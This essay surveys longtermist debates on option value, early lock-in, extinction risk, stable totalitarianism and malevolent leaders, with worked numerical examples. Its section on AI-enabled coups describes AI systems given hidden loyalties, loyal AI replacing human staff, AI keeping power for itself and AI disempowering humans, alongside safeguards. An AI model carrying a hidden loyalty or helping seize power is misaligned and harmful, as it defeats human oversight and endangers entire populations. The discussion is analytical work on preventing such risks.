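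The comparison illustrates the logical point well, but it overstates how much the two camps disagree. The paperclip makers give suffering no weight, whereas a classical utilitarian would refuse to create a future in which suffering outweighed happiness. A suffering-focused person who leaves the decision to classical utilitarians therefore gets some protection against such a future.

Tomasik adds that even a person who keeps their own options open may lose their ideals, become selfish or fall under corrupting influences. So their later self needs to have the same values, or to have changed them in a way their earlier self would accept.

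### An example: whether to settle space

The two camps can disagree about waiting even when they agree on all the facts, as the following example shows. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a civilisation can expand into space, permanently ban expansion, or wait. Expansion leads to one of two equally likely states. In state G, it produces 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. In state B, it produces 40 units of happiness and 70 of suffering. Not expanding produces no happiness or suffering. The civilisation loses nothing by waiting, and it learns whether expansion would lead to G or B.

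To a classical utilitarian, expansion is worth +80 in state G and −30 in state B. The two states are equally likely, so expanding now is worth 25 on average. If classical utilitarians wait and then decide, they will expand in state G and stay at home in state B, where staying is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 40 on average, and their option value is the difference, 15.

Strict suffering-minimisers, such as pure negative utilitarians, count only suffering. For them, expansion is worth −20 in state G and −70 in state B, so expanding now is worth −45, and a permanent ban is worth 0. If they made the later decision themselves, they would choose a ban in either state, so they would gain nothing from learning the state and their option value would be zero.

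If classical utilitarians make the later decision, they will expand in state G and stay at home in state B. The suffering-minimiser then gets −20 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of −10. For the suffering-minimiser, waiting is therefore 35 better than expanding now but 10 worse than a permanent ban, which gives an option value of −10.

Option value can be negative for classical utilitarians too. If suffering-minimisers were going to make the later decision, they would ban expansion, so waiting would be worth 0 to a classical utilitarian, who could get 25 by expanding at once. For each camp, option value is positive or zero if that camp will make the later decision, and negative if the other camp will make it.

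### Comparing waiting with an uncertain lock-in

A suffering-minimiser with the power to impose a ban would do so in this example. But they probably won't have that power, and premise 2 is about lock-in by whoever gets it. So suppose early lock-in happens before anyone knows the state, and leads to expansion with probability *q* and a permanent ban otherwise.

Early lock-in is then worth −45*q* to the suffering-minimiser, and waiting is worth −10. The suffering-minimiser prefers waiting only if *q* is greater than 10/45, or about 0.22. If the groups likely to seize control are ambitious and expansionist, so that *q* is 0.8, early lock-in is worth −36 and waiting is much better. If they are mostly cautious and *q* is 0.1, early lock-in is worth −4.5, so the suffering-minimiser should prefer it to waiting.

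The classical utilitarian gets 25*q* from early lock-in, which is never more than 25, and 40 from waiting, so they prefer waiting at every value of *q*. The two camps agree in this example if *q* is above 0.22 and disagree if it is below.

The later chooser may also ignore what they learn. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they will expand regardless, perhaps because expansion brings them power or wealth. For the suffering-minimiser, waiting then has an equal chance of being worth −45 or −10, an average of −27.5, and the threshold for *q* rises to about 0.61. The classical utilitarian still prefers waiting, which is worth 32.5 to them.

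A chance that the later chooser will ban expansion regardless has the opposite effect. If that chance is 50 per cent, waiting is worth −5 to the suffering-minimiser and 20 to the classical utilitarian. The classical utilitarian then prefers early lock-in if *q* is above 0.8.

| Later chooser | Value of waiting to the suffering-minimiser | Suffering-minimiser prefers waiting if | Value of waiting to the classical utilitarian | Classical utilitarian prefers waiting if |
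|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expands only in state G | −10 | *q* is above 0.22 | 40 | always |
| 50% chance of expanding regardless | −27.5 | *q* is above 0.61 | 32.5 | always |
| 50% chance of a ban regardless | −5 | *q* is above 0.11 | 20 | *q* is below 0.8 |

In the first two rows, classical utilitarians look like reliable opponents of early lock-in because the later chooser either shares their values or errs towards expansion, which they think is good on average. In the third row, the later chooser might be too cautious by their standards, so they too might stop opposing early lock-in, as suffering-focused utilitarians might.

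A similar disagreement arose in the discussion of the 2023 forum post. One commenter suggested that reducing the risk of undesirable lock-ins seems good however valuable the future is likely to be. The post's author replied that this is not strictly true, since a bad lock-in might prevent something worse. A suffering-minimiser with a low estimate of *q* might say the same about a rigid world government that never leaves the solar system. Such a government might cause much suffering on Earth, but it would prevent far more elsewhere.

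### Milder views and moral doubt

The strict suffering-minimiser is an extreme case. A more moderate negative-leaning utilitarian might give suffering twice the weight of happiness. For them, expansion is worth +60 in state G and −100 in state B. Expanding now is therefore worth −20, while a ban is worth 0. Like the classical utilitarian, they want to expand in state G and stay at home in state B, so waiting is worth 30 to them even if classical utilitarians make the later decision. Because their best choice now is a ban worth 0, their option value is also 30, twice the classical utilitarian's.

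So a mild suffering-focused view can give someone more reason to wait than classical utilitarianism does. For the classical utilitarian, learning prevents a loss of 30 in state B. Someone who gives suffering double weight would do best to choose a ban without more information, and learning lets them gain 60 in state G.

The agreement ends when suffering has five times the weight of happiness. At that weight, expansion in state G is worth zero, and above it a permanent ban is better than waiting for classical utilitarians to choose. With a weight of 10, expanding now is worth −380 and waiting is worth −50, so someone who holds this view prefers waiting to an uncertain lock-in only if *q* is above about 0.13. As the weight increases, this cutoff approaches the strict minimiser's 0.22. A lexical-threshold view would also favour the ban if some of the suffering in state G were bad enough to pass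 its threshold.

Where the line falls depends entirely on the invented numbers. But a similar line will often exist, and it may divide suffering-focused utilitarians from each other instead of from classical utilitarians.

The example also assumes that everyone is certain of their moral view, which few thoughtful people are. Suppose a suffering-minimiser thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that classical utilitarianism is correct, and scores the two views on a common scale. Waiting for classical utilitarians to choose is then worth 40 if classical utilitarianism is correct and −10 if it isn't, an average of 5 when weighted by probability. A ban is still worth 0, and expanding now is worth −24. So this person should wait, as should anyone who gives classical utilitarianism more than a 20 per cent chance.

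The case for waiting would be even stronger if later choosers would discover which view is correct and act on it. They would expand in state G if classical utilitarianism were correct and ban expansion if it were not. Waiting would then be worth 12 to the person with 30 per cent doubt, and more than a ban to anyone with any doubt. This is close to the original sense of option value, with moral truth as one of the things to learn. But it depends on what later choosers will value, and on whether their values change through better reasoning or through the corrupting influences that worry Tomasik.

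Putting both theories on a common scale is also a large assumption. Neither theory determines how its units of value compare with the other's. If the suffering-minimiser multiplied all the scores of their own view by ten, waiting would beat a ban only if they gave classical utilitarianism more than about a 71 per cent chance of being true.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, waiting has no downside and keeps both options open until the truth is known. In reality, people and animals may suffer during the delay, some chances to do good may disappear, and a group may seize power before it ends. Each of these lowers the value of waiting, though not necessarily by the same amount for both camps. Learning may also be slow and partial, and people are unlikely to get conclusive evidence that the world is in state G.

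The example also oversimplifies the permanent ban. The ban scores 0 because the example ignores all the happiness and suffering on Earth. Enforcing it for ever would take a power at least as great as the world governments that Hanson fears. A suffering-minimiser would be taking a serious risk by counting on such a power to do nothing except prevent expansion.

Early lock-in can have worse results than careless expansion. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of leading to a cruel empire with 500 units of suffering and otherwise leads to a ban, and that waiting would remove the danger of the empire. Early lock-in then has an expected value of −50 for the suffering-minimiser, who should prefer to wait for the classical utilitarians even though nine in ten lock-ins would produce the ban the suffering-minimiser wants. A few extreme outcomes can therefore matter more than *q*.

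The choice is also all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value need to be modified when there are many levels of development instead of two. For example, a civilisation could settle a few star systems first, or expand everywhere under strict rules against cruelty. Suppose more careful expansion in state G produced 90 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. The classical utilitarian would get 85 instead of 80, and the suffering-minimiser −5 instead of −20. With that option available, waiting for classical utilitarians to choose would be worth −2.5 to the suffering-minimiser, and the threshold for *q* would fall from 0.22 to about 0.06.

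Finally, someone is always there to make the later decision. Because the example leaves out extinction, it does not settle whether human survival itself keeps good options open.

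## Whether human survival keeps good options open

Waiting is valuable because it lets people decide later, but if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to decide. Some philosophers conclude that we should prevent extinction even if we doubt that the future will be good. They reason that our descendants will know more than we do and can still choose extinction if their prospects look terrible, whereas nobody can bring humanity back. MacAskill argued along these lines in 2014, writing that if we survive, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct" later or, more realistically, of greatly reducing the population. In 2013, Nick Bostrom had argued that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Rozendal's master's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term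 Future* (2019), examines both versions of the argument.

The argument is attractive because it seems to let us avoid the very hard question of how to evaluate human extinction. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* considers this question on negative, total, critical-level and average utilitarianism, among other views, and these theories can give very different answers. If our descendants could settle the dispute and act on the answer, we would not have to. Classical utilitarians who expect a happy future already have a reason to prevent extinction, so the argument matters most to people who are suffering-focused or undecided. Gloor reports that some supporters of the argument would make preventing extinction a top priority even if they saw only a 1 to 20 per cent chance that an upside-focused view is right.

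### What our descendants would have to do better

In their 2018 essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction is good on most consequentialist views, but option value plays only a small part in their case. In assessing it, they focus on the decision whether to settle space, because nearly everyone who might ever live would live in a future with space settlement. Leaving that decision to our descendants helps only if they would make it better than we would, by the standards we would hold after careful reflection.

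Our descendants might well have better values than we do. We find many of our ancestors' moral views repugnant, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz see no reason for moral change to stop now. Our descendants may also reason more clearly and understand better what life in space would be like. But if they concluded that expansion would be bad, they would still have to act on that conclusion, even if expansion promised great wealth. They would also have to coordinate well enough to restrain everybody, since a single group could start expansion by launching its own ships.

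Their values would not have to match ours exactly. Suppose we cared only about relieving pain, and they cared equally about relieving pain, creating beauty and gaining knowledge. They might still relieve more pain than we could, because they would know much more.

The other requirements leave less room for failure. A society that sees that expansion would be terrible, and wants to prevent it, will still fail if it cannot stop every group determined to expand. If our descendants had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of the four requirements (values, knowledge, willingness and coordination), and the chances were independent, their chance of meeting all four would be only 24 per cent. The chances probably aren't independent, because a society that reflects well may also govern itself well. But the chance of meeting all four cannot be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one.

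Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a model in which the option value was 0.07 when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. If the possible values form a bell curve centred on zero, an ideal chooser who stops if and only if the future would be bad gains about 0.22, so in the model our descendants get roughly a third of the possible benefit. That could be decisive for someone who thinks the future is about as likely to be good as bad, but not for someone who expects it to be clearly bad.

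They think this kind of option value is very unlikely to be negative. It would be negative only if our descendants renounced space for moral reasons in just those cases where we, after reflection, would have approved of settling it. This is reassuring only if their values overlap with the values we would hold after reflection. A classical utilitarian who expects suffering-minimisers to make the later decision cannot count on that overlap, as the example of the space-settling civilisation showed. Rozendal also points out that a small group able to end humanity could do so even when the future looked excellent.

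### Who would control the worst futures

In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of the thesis that also circulates separately, Rozendal argues that the option to stop is useful only if a future humanity would be both able and willing to change course. But a civilisation that is wise, powerful and well coordinated will probably have a good future anyway. The futures people fear most come from civilisations that are powerful but unwise or badly coordinated, and these would not use the option.

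Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection, using invented numbers for the value of settling space. Their indifferent actors might be AI systems that care about nobody's welfare. Their good actors reflect carefully and act on their conclusions, so they would not settle space if they concluded that a suffering-focused view was right.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent actors settle space | Good actors settle space | Good actors choose whether to settle |
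|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 | +100 |

If the two kinds of actor are equally likely and the suffering-focused view is correct, the future is worth −55 without the option and −50 with it. The option removes all the harm that good actors would do, but that harm is a small part of the total.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* questions whether the inhabitants of a terrible world could reflect and coordinate well enough to end it, since if they could, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?"

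Gloor thinks the argument gives suffering-focused people the wrong priorities. If they followed it, they would secure humanity's survival now and leave moral philosophy to later generations. Those generations would act on a suffering-focused view only if thoughtful altruists were already in charge, which is when such action is least needed. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where events unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. People who want to prevent that may have to act before the long reflection.

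In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni describes two ways humanity could lose control. People might settle space before they have reflected enough together, and the distances between their civilisations would then make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a change of mind on Earth would reach distant settlers far too late. Alternatively, AI systems might permanently disempower humans and then cause s-risks themselves. In both cases Earth-originating intelligence would survive, but humanity would lose the option to stop.

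Tomasik is even more pessimistic, and doubts that careful human reflection would make the future safe. In a comment on the 2023 post, he says reflective people might accept enormous s-risks for enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, severely punish outsiders and dissenters, or value free will above preventing harm. If he is right, even the good actors in the table could do far more than 10 units of harm.

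The objection is weakest for honest mistakes. A well-meaning civilisation might create billions of digital workers and only later discover that they suffer. Although its world had been terrible, it would then be able and willing to change course. It would surely improve the workers' lives or stop creating more workers rather than end civilisation. Rozendal notes that extinction would be its best choice only if it had no other way to improve its prospects. So the most valuable option that survival preserves is probably the chance to correct mistakes, and early lock-in can remove that chance even if humanity survives.

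None of this is a reason to make extinction more likely. The 2023 post explicitly rejects that conclusion, as does Gloor, who wants suffering-focused people to look for cooperative ways to improve the future.

### Where survival still helps

Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction a good deal more important. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and the people who had reflected could reduce it. They might also discover something, perhaps about ethics in an infinite universe, that changed which risks seemed worst.

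Gloor also suggests that people's conclusions after reflection may be correlated with how good the future is. Suppose that, on an upside-focused view, the future would be worth 100 if most people came to accept that view, because they would then work to create happiness. If they did not, it would be worth 20. If both outcomes are equally likely, the future's expected value today is 60, which is too low for the case in which most people accept the view. Gloor thinks option value becomes highly relevant for someone who gives upside-focused views a reasonably large chance of being right, but not for someone who gives them only a small chance.

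Survivors might also relieve suffering that exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate very roughly that our descendants would relieve up to twice as much suffering as they caused. They assume that future agents would devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse after reflection as to directly opposed aims. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone can justify, and at that ratio our descendants would cause more suffering than they relieved. The estimate mainly shows how much the result depends on a guess about this ratio, since we have so little evidence about alien life or our descendants' motives.

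Extinction may not leave the universe empty, as MacAskill's estimates about other species and aliens suggested. Suppose a pessimist thinks human space settlement would be bad. They also think that if humans died out, another civilisation would settle the same region with probability *p*, and that its settlement would be *x* times as bad. Extinction is then worse than survival if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. The other civilisation has to be more than twice as bad as ours if *p* is 0.5, and more than ten times as bad if *p* is 0.1. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself, so *p* is close to 1 for that kind of extinction. Even a strongly suffering-focused person therefore has reason to prevent it if they expect the AI to be crueller than human settlers.

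Other catastrophes would often leave a damaged civilisation rather than an empty planet. Gloor guesses that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of only delaying space settlement, because the survivors would eventually rebuild. They might rebuild with worse values or less international cooperation, which would be bad for both camps. But preventing every such catastrophe would also make space settlement more likely, and Gloor tentatively thinks that, for suffering-focused people, this harm outweighs the benefit of a more stable world.

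### Preventing lock-in without settling the value of survival

Preventing extinction is only one way to keep options open. Another is to prevent a cruel ruler, a reckless company or an indifferent AI from deciding everyone's future. The dispute about extinction can still make option value in general look discredited. One reader of the 2023 post asked its author to change the title because they feared people would take it to mean that trying to increase option value never works.

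Preventing extinction ensures that somebody will be around later, but it does little to determine who will have power. This weakens the argument that human survival keeps good options open, because the people in power may never be willing to change course. Preventing a bad lock-in addresses this problem because it can keep such people out of power.

Like Baumann's common ground, this approach avoids the question of whether the future is worth having. Someone who expects an open future to be worth −10 and a particular lock-in to be worth −50 may wish for neither, but they still have reason to prevent the lock-in. Someone who values the open future at +1,000 and the lock-in at +5 has the same reason.

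Other longtermists drew a similar contrast in an Effective Altruism Forum *Discussion Thread* (2025). Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that reducing existential risk from AI is almost entirely about increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. Another participant thought that the value of survival was positive but not robustly so, and that improving the future was more robustly positive if people could do it.

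Preventing lock-in doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. According to one version of the option value argument, discussed in the 2023 post, if we avoid moderately bad lock-ins soon, future people can coordinate to prevent s-risks. This argument has much the same flaw as the one about extinction. Future people may choose badly even if they are free to choose, or they may compete so fiercely that nobody really chooses.

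The post is therefore right to reject the claim that reducing undesirable lock-ins is always good. If "undesirable" means worse than what would otherwise happen, the claim is true but isn't very informative. If it means bad, or merely much worse than the best possible future, the claim is false, because a mediocre lock-in might prevent something worse.

How often this happens depends partly on one's moral view. For example, a suffering-minimiser might score a stagnant world government that would never leave Earth at −5 for the suffering it allows, while a classical utilitarian might score it at +5 for its modest surplus of happiness. Without that government, the future stays open and may go well or badly. If it goes well, there is almost no suffering, so the suffering-minimiser scores it at −1, while the classical utilitarian scores it at +1,000. If it goes badly, both score it at −200.

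The suffering-minimiser should prevent the stagnant government only if the chance that an open future goes badly is below about 2 per cent, while the classical utilitarian should prevent it if that chance is below about 83 per cent. So if both put the chance at 5 per cent, they will disagree about whether to prevent this lock-in, even though neither wants it for its own sake. They would still agree on preventing a regime certain to be as bad as the worst open future, since both would score it at −200 and expect better from keeping the future open.

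The suffering-minimiser's case for tolerating the stagnant government also requires confidence that the government will stay mediocre. An open future with a 5 per cent chance of going badly is worth about −11 to the suffering-minimiser, so the government would be the worse choice if it had more than about a 3 per cent chance of becoming a regime worth −200. DiGiovanni warns that it may be very hard to tell which long-lasting states of the world are most likely to lead to s-risks. Few people could honestly claim to know a permanent government's future to within 3 per cent.

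## How a small group could take power and keep it indefinitely

Whether a permanent government stays mediocre or turns cruel depends partly on who runs it and how they came to power. The kind of permanent government many longtermists fear most is stable totalitarianism, a regime with near-total control over its subjects and no likely way of ending. No totalitarian regime has lasted indefinitely so far. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan writes that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that the main ones didn't last very long. He asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. If they were unlucky, a better-equipped group might keep power indefinitely.

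### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan thinks totalitarian rulers mainly wanted to turn ordinary, fairly selfish people into willing servants of the regime, not just make them obey. He thinks the rulers needed terror, a single party, an all-embracing ideology and control of the economy because people resist being changed in this way. Dictatorships that demand less of their people have been much more durable.

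Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and could have ruled for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his generals favoured. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. In 1985 the party leadership chose Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let farming become private in practice and moved towards free markets. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

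Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so the failures of these systems don't explain why they changed. Caplan concludes that the new leaders could have kept sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve them, but were unwilling to.

The communist record suggests that rulers depend less on the public than on the officials, soldiers and police who control it. This counts against the economist Ludwig von Mises's view, discussed in Caplan (2008), that even an autocrat has to give the people what they want. Étienne de La Boétie had a similar idea in the sixteenth century. If Mises were right, a dictator would be in the most danger during a famine that the government caused, which does not seem to have been the case under communism.

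Caplan argues that the successors lost their nerve mainly because they could see how other people lived. Senior party members were the most likely to travel abroad, where people were plainly richer and happier. A totalitarian state could keep its future leaders from making this comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and eventually fall so far behind that they could remove it at little risk to themselves.

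A reader of Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a commentary on Orwell's *1984*, offers another explanation, which is that dictators get rid of anyone almost as ruthless as they are, so only milder people are left to succeed them. North Korea may be an exception because power passes within one family, though another reader doubts that family succession selects for brutality.

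There are very few cases to test any of this on. Caplan notes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically one data point. Still, a defeat in war and two deaths from old age don't seem to follow from a law of history, so it would be rash to count on the next totalitarian regime collapsing by itself.

### Which of these causes AI could weaken

Caplan thinks that better surveillance, such as the two-way television screens Orwell imagined, would do little to make a real regime last longer, since the Soviet state after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He therefore worries more about technologies that would help a regime choose its leaders, such as brain scans that detect doubt and genetic screening for conformity, and about life extension, which would make succession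 rare.

Advanced AI could do more than detect doubt among officials, because it could replace the officials.

| What ended or softened past regimes | How AI could weaken it | What might still threaten the regime |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died and a milder one took over | AI systems could go on enforcing the founder's aims | The systems' goals may drift, or the founder may have a change of heart |
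| Foreign rivals won | A large lead in AI could leave no serious rivals | Rivals may catch up or steal the technology |
| Senior officials lost faith | AI could do most of their work | The few remaining insiders may fall out |
| Soldiers and police refused orders | Machines could do their jobs | The machines may refuse too, if their makers trained them to |

The first row is compatible with Sandberg's estimate that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. That average covers all dictators, and most of them lose power in other ways before old age can kill them. Stalin and Mao had already dealt with their rivals, and Caplan thinks they would still be in power today if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Longer lives may therefore matter most for the regimes that people fear most.

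The second row is the most disputed. In 2006, Nick Bostrom suggested that a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough secret for long enough. MacAskill in effect answers Caplan by arguing that AI could turn a small lead into a decisive one, in which case the leader might not need to keep the secret for long.

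A regime could also escape Caplan's dilemma without conquering everyone. In *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the world between them. None of their officials can see a better way of life abroad, and each state has to keep up only with two other stagnant ones. Their danger would be secession, because any new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

### Taking power without many helpers

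AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with a researcher at Forethought, starts with how coups work without AI. Coups have always needed people to hold the streets, run the ministries and keep the power stations going, and any of these people can refuse or warn the other side.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6 per cent. If the plot needs only five people, the chance is 77 per cent. Real conspirators don't decide independently, since an officer is more likely to join a coup that others have already joined, but needing fewer people still removes many chances for someone to refuse.

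*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could remove this need for cooperation. First, political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. This could look like ordinary modernisation and need no conspiracy at the start. For example, a president might automate the army to save money and realise only later that nobody in it can refuse an order.

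The second way is for people who control an AI project to give its systems a hidden loyalty. Governments and armies might then adopt those systems after testing them and finding nothing wrong. The third way is for a few people to have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons development. They can then build up their power until a coup is easy, even if most of the world's AI systems are loyal to nobody in particular.

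The first route seems the hardest to dismiss because it requires only AI that can do the jobs and a law that is vague about whose orders the AI should follow. The second requires a hidden loyalty that survives every inspection, and the third requires a big lead over competitors.

A private company could take power. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson also discussed whether a single company could dominate the world economy, and whether one country could outgrow all the others. A reader of a later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, argued that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence, it will by default stop being a liberal democracy, because a chief executive or a board will govern the AI. The same reader thought it quite plausible that the government would take some control before then. Government control would help only if it were subject to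 checks, since otherwise it would replace one small group with another.

Anyone who uses AI to seize power takes a large risk. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI, and couldn't easily use other people to control it during the coup. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but probably not the plotters we should worry about most.

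### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against misuse that bind their own leaders, to check their systems for hidden loyalties, and to share their best systems with several independent groups so that nobody has exclusive access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and to supervise the leading projects more closely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's product would not reach the whole army.

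Human soldiers can each decide whether to disobey an order, but copies of one AI model will probably all obey or all refuse. These safeguards are therefore strong if the model's makers have trained it well, because the plotters can't find a willing copy. But if they have trained it badly, or someone has tampered with it, there may be no honest copy to raise the alarm.

It is also unclear what a loyal system should do in a real constitutional crisis, when each side claims the law supports it. Telling machines to obey the law doesn't settle who interprets it. One answer is to have them refuse to help either side until a court or legislature has ruled, but a usurper may control the court. Another is to keep enough humans in the army and civil service that they could still stop a takeover by refusing to cooperate. That would be slower and more expensive, and a country that fears its rivals may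 not accept those disadvantages.

Sharing access also carries a risk, because the more groups that can use the most capable systems, the more chances a reckless or cruel one has to misuse them. Davidson and the Future of Life Institute's host discussed monitoring and controlled access, which would let outsiders use a system while limiting what they could do with it. They also discussed using AI to preserve checks and balances. For instance, AI could help a small parliamentary committee examine an executive that had thousands of AI staff.

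Suffering-focused and classical utilitarians can both support most of these safeguards against a coup without deciding what the future should contain. The exception is an army of machines that would permanently obey the present constitution. It would prevent a coup, but it would also lock in that constitution, and people who think the constitution neglects animals or digital minds would have reason to object.

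### The personalities of dictators

So far nothing has depended on who the plotters are. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that it matters a great deal. They focus on people who score very highly on at least some of four traits, which psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for personal gain, with little regard for morality.
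- Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's own importance with a great need for admiration.
- Psychopathy involves callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

The traits tend to occur together, and some psychologists think one general factor underlies them, much as general intelligence underlies performance on different mental tests. The traits also vary in degree: many people enjoy a rival's small embarrassments, but very few would kill an old friend to secure their position. The number of malevolent people therefore depends on where one draws the line. If the top 1 per cent of the population counts as malevolent, there are about 80 million such people, far more than the number of powerful jobs in the world.

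Althaus and Baumann suspect that such people are more common among leaders than in the general population. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power and fame, so they are more likely to seek power. Their traits may also help them succeed, especially during revolutions and civil conflicts, when people who are reluctant to betray or kill are at a disadvantage. The evidence from business and politics is only suggestive. One study found that politicians with autocratic tendencies score higher on dark traits, but the scores came from experts whom Althaus and Baumann describe as potentially biased.

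This selection matters for premise 2 of the argument against early lock-in, because the people who might lock in their values are not a random sample of humanity. Someone who seizes power quickly and alone probably wanted it badly and was willing to break rules to get it. A slower process that needs many people's consent gives others more time to notice and object.

The best-known cases are extreme. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and turned repeatedly on former comrades. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the hanging of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film over and over. But nobody can now test these leaders' personalities, and Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

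### Detecting malevolent people

Even living leaders are hard to assess, because most tests are interviews or questionnaires and a clever candidate can lie. The commonly used Psychopathy Checklist has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first group and low on the second are probably the most dangerous, because they can control themselves. These people rarely end up in prison, where researchers have done much of their work on psychopathy.

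Contemporaries often misjudged the worst dictators. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill said Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". Some of these remarks may have been diplomatic, but plenty of intellectuals who had no diplomatic reason to praise these men also admired them.

Althaus and Baumann mainly propose developing tests that people can't manipulate, perhaps based on brain imaging, and using them on heads of government, company leaders and those who oversee advanced AI. Former colleagues could also rate candidates, though a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. A government could misuse the tests to label its opponents psychopaths.

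Even a fairly accurate test, honestly administered, would make many mistakes. Suppose one in 100 candidates for high office is malevolent, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, it will flag nine malevolent people and about 50 others, so roughly 85 per cent of those flagged will be innocent. If one candidate in ten is malevolent, the share of innocent people among those flagged falls to a third. So the test is useful for barring people from office only if Althaus and Baumann are right that malevolent people are much more common among those who seek power. Otherwise, it might be better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, as in the background checks for a top-secret security clearance.

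Their more familiar proposals are to protect democracy, reduce political instability, reward cooperation between parties and have more women in leadership, since dark traits are more common among men. They also discuss selecting embryos against extreme dark traits if genetic enhancement happens anyway, but warn that a regime could use the same technique to breed out rebellion, which is one of Caplan's fears. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates the area as "sometimes recommended". It thinks the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future but knows of fewer good opportunities than in its top priority areas.

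### Personality, ideology or imbalance of power

There are good reasons not to put too much weight on personality. Power corrupts people, so some dictators may have become cruel only after taking power. Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual leaders' traits. They chose to work on personality partly because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or defend the rule of law.

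Their best evidence that leaders still matter is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev did much less harm than Stalin, even though they broadly shared his Marxism-Leninism. Caplan uses the same history to explain why totalitarianism ended, and it fits both accounts. But it is not a clean test of the leader's effect, since Khrushchev inherited a country that Stalin had already terrorised and had fewer rivals left to fear.

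*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later paper by Althaus and several colleagues, defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They judge that it was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. By their count, fanatical actors were responsible for 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence in that period, totalitarian regimes for 60 per cent, and democracies for less than 3 per cent. The first two groups overlap heavily. They say they aren't historians and are unsure of many of their classifications, but it would take many errors to reverse the gap between democracies and the other two groups.

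Fanatics may be more likely than selfish dictators to attempt a lock-in. A selfish ruler who expects to die has little reason to care what people believe in a thousand years, whereas a fanatic does care and sees further reflection as a threat to a truth he thinks he already knows. Hitler, Lenin and Mao, at least, held their violent convictions years before they took power. Althaus adds in a comment that once AI has made everyone rich, people may argue less about how to create jobs and more about what is ultimately valuable, the subject on which fanatics are least able to compromise.

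On the other hand, fanatics are weak at present. The essay counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule, which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. Dogma also leads to poor science and bad strategy. The Nazi nuclear programme, for example, failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". These handicaps add up over time, so they protect the world better if advanced AI comes late than if it comes soon. They offer little protection against a fanatic who rises within a rich democracy or an AI company.

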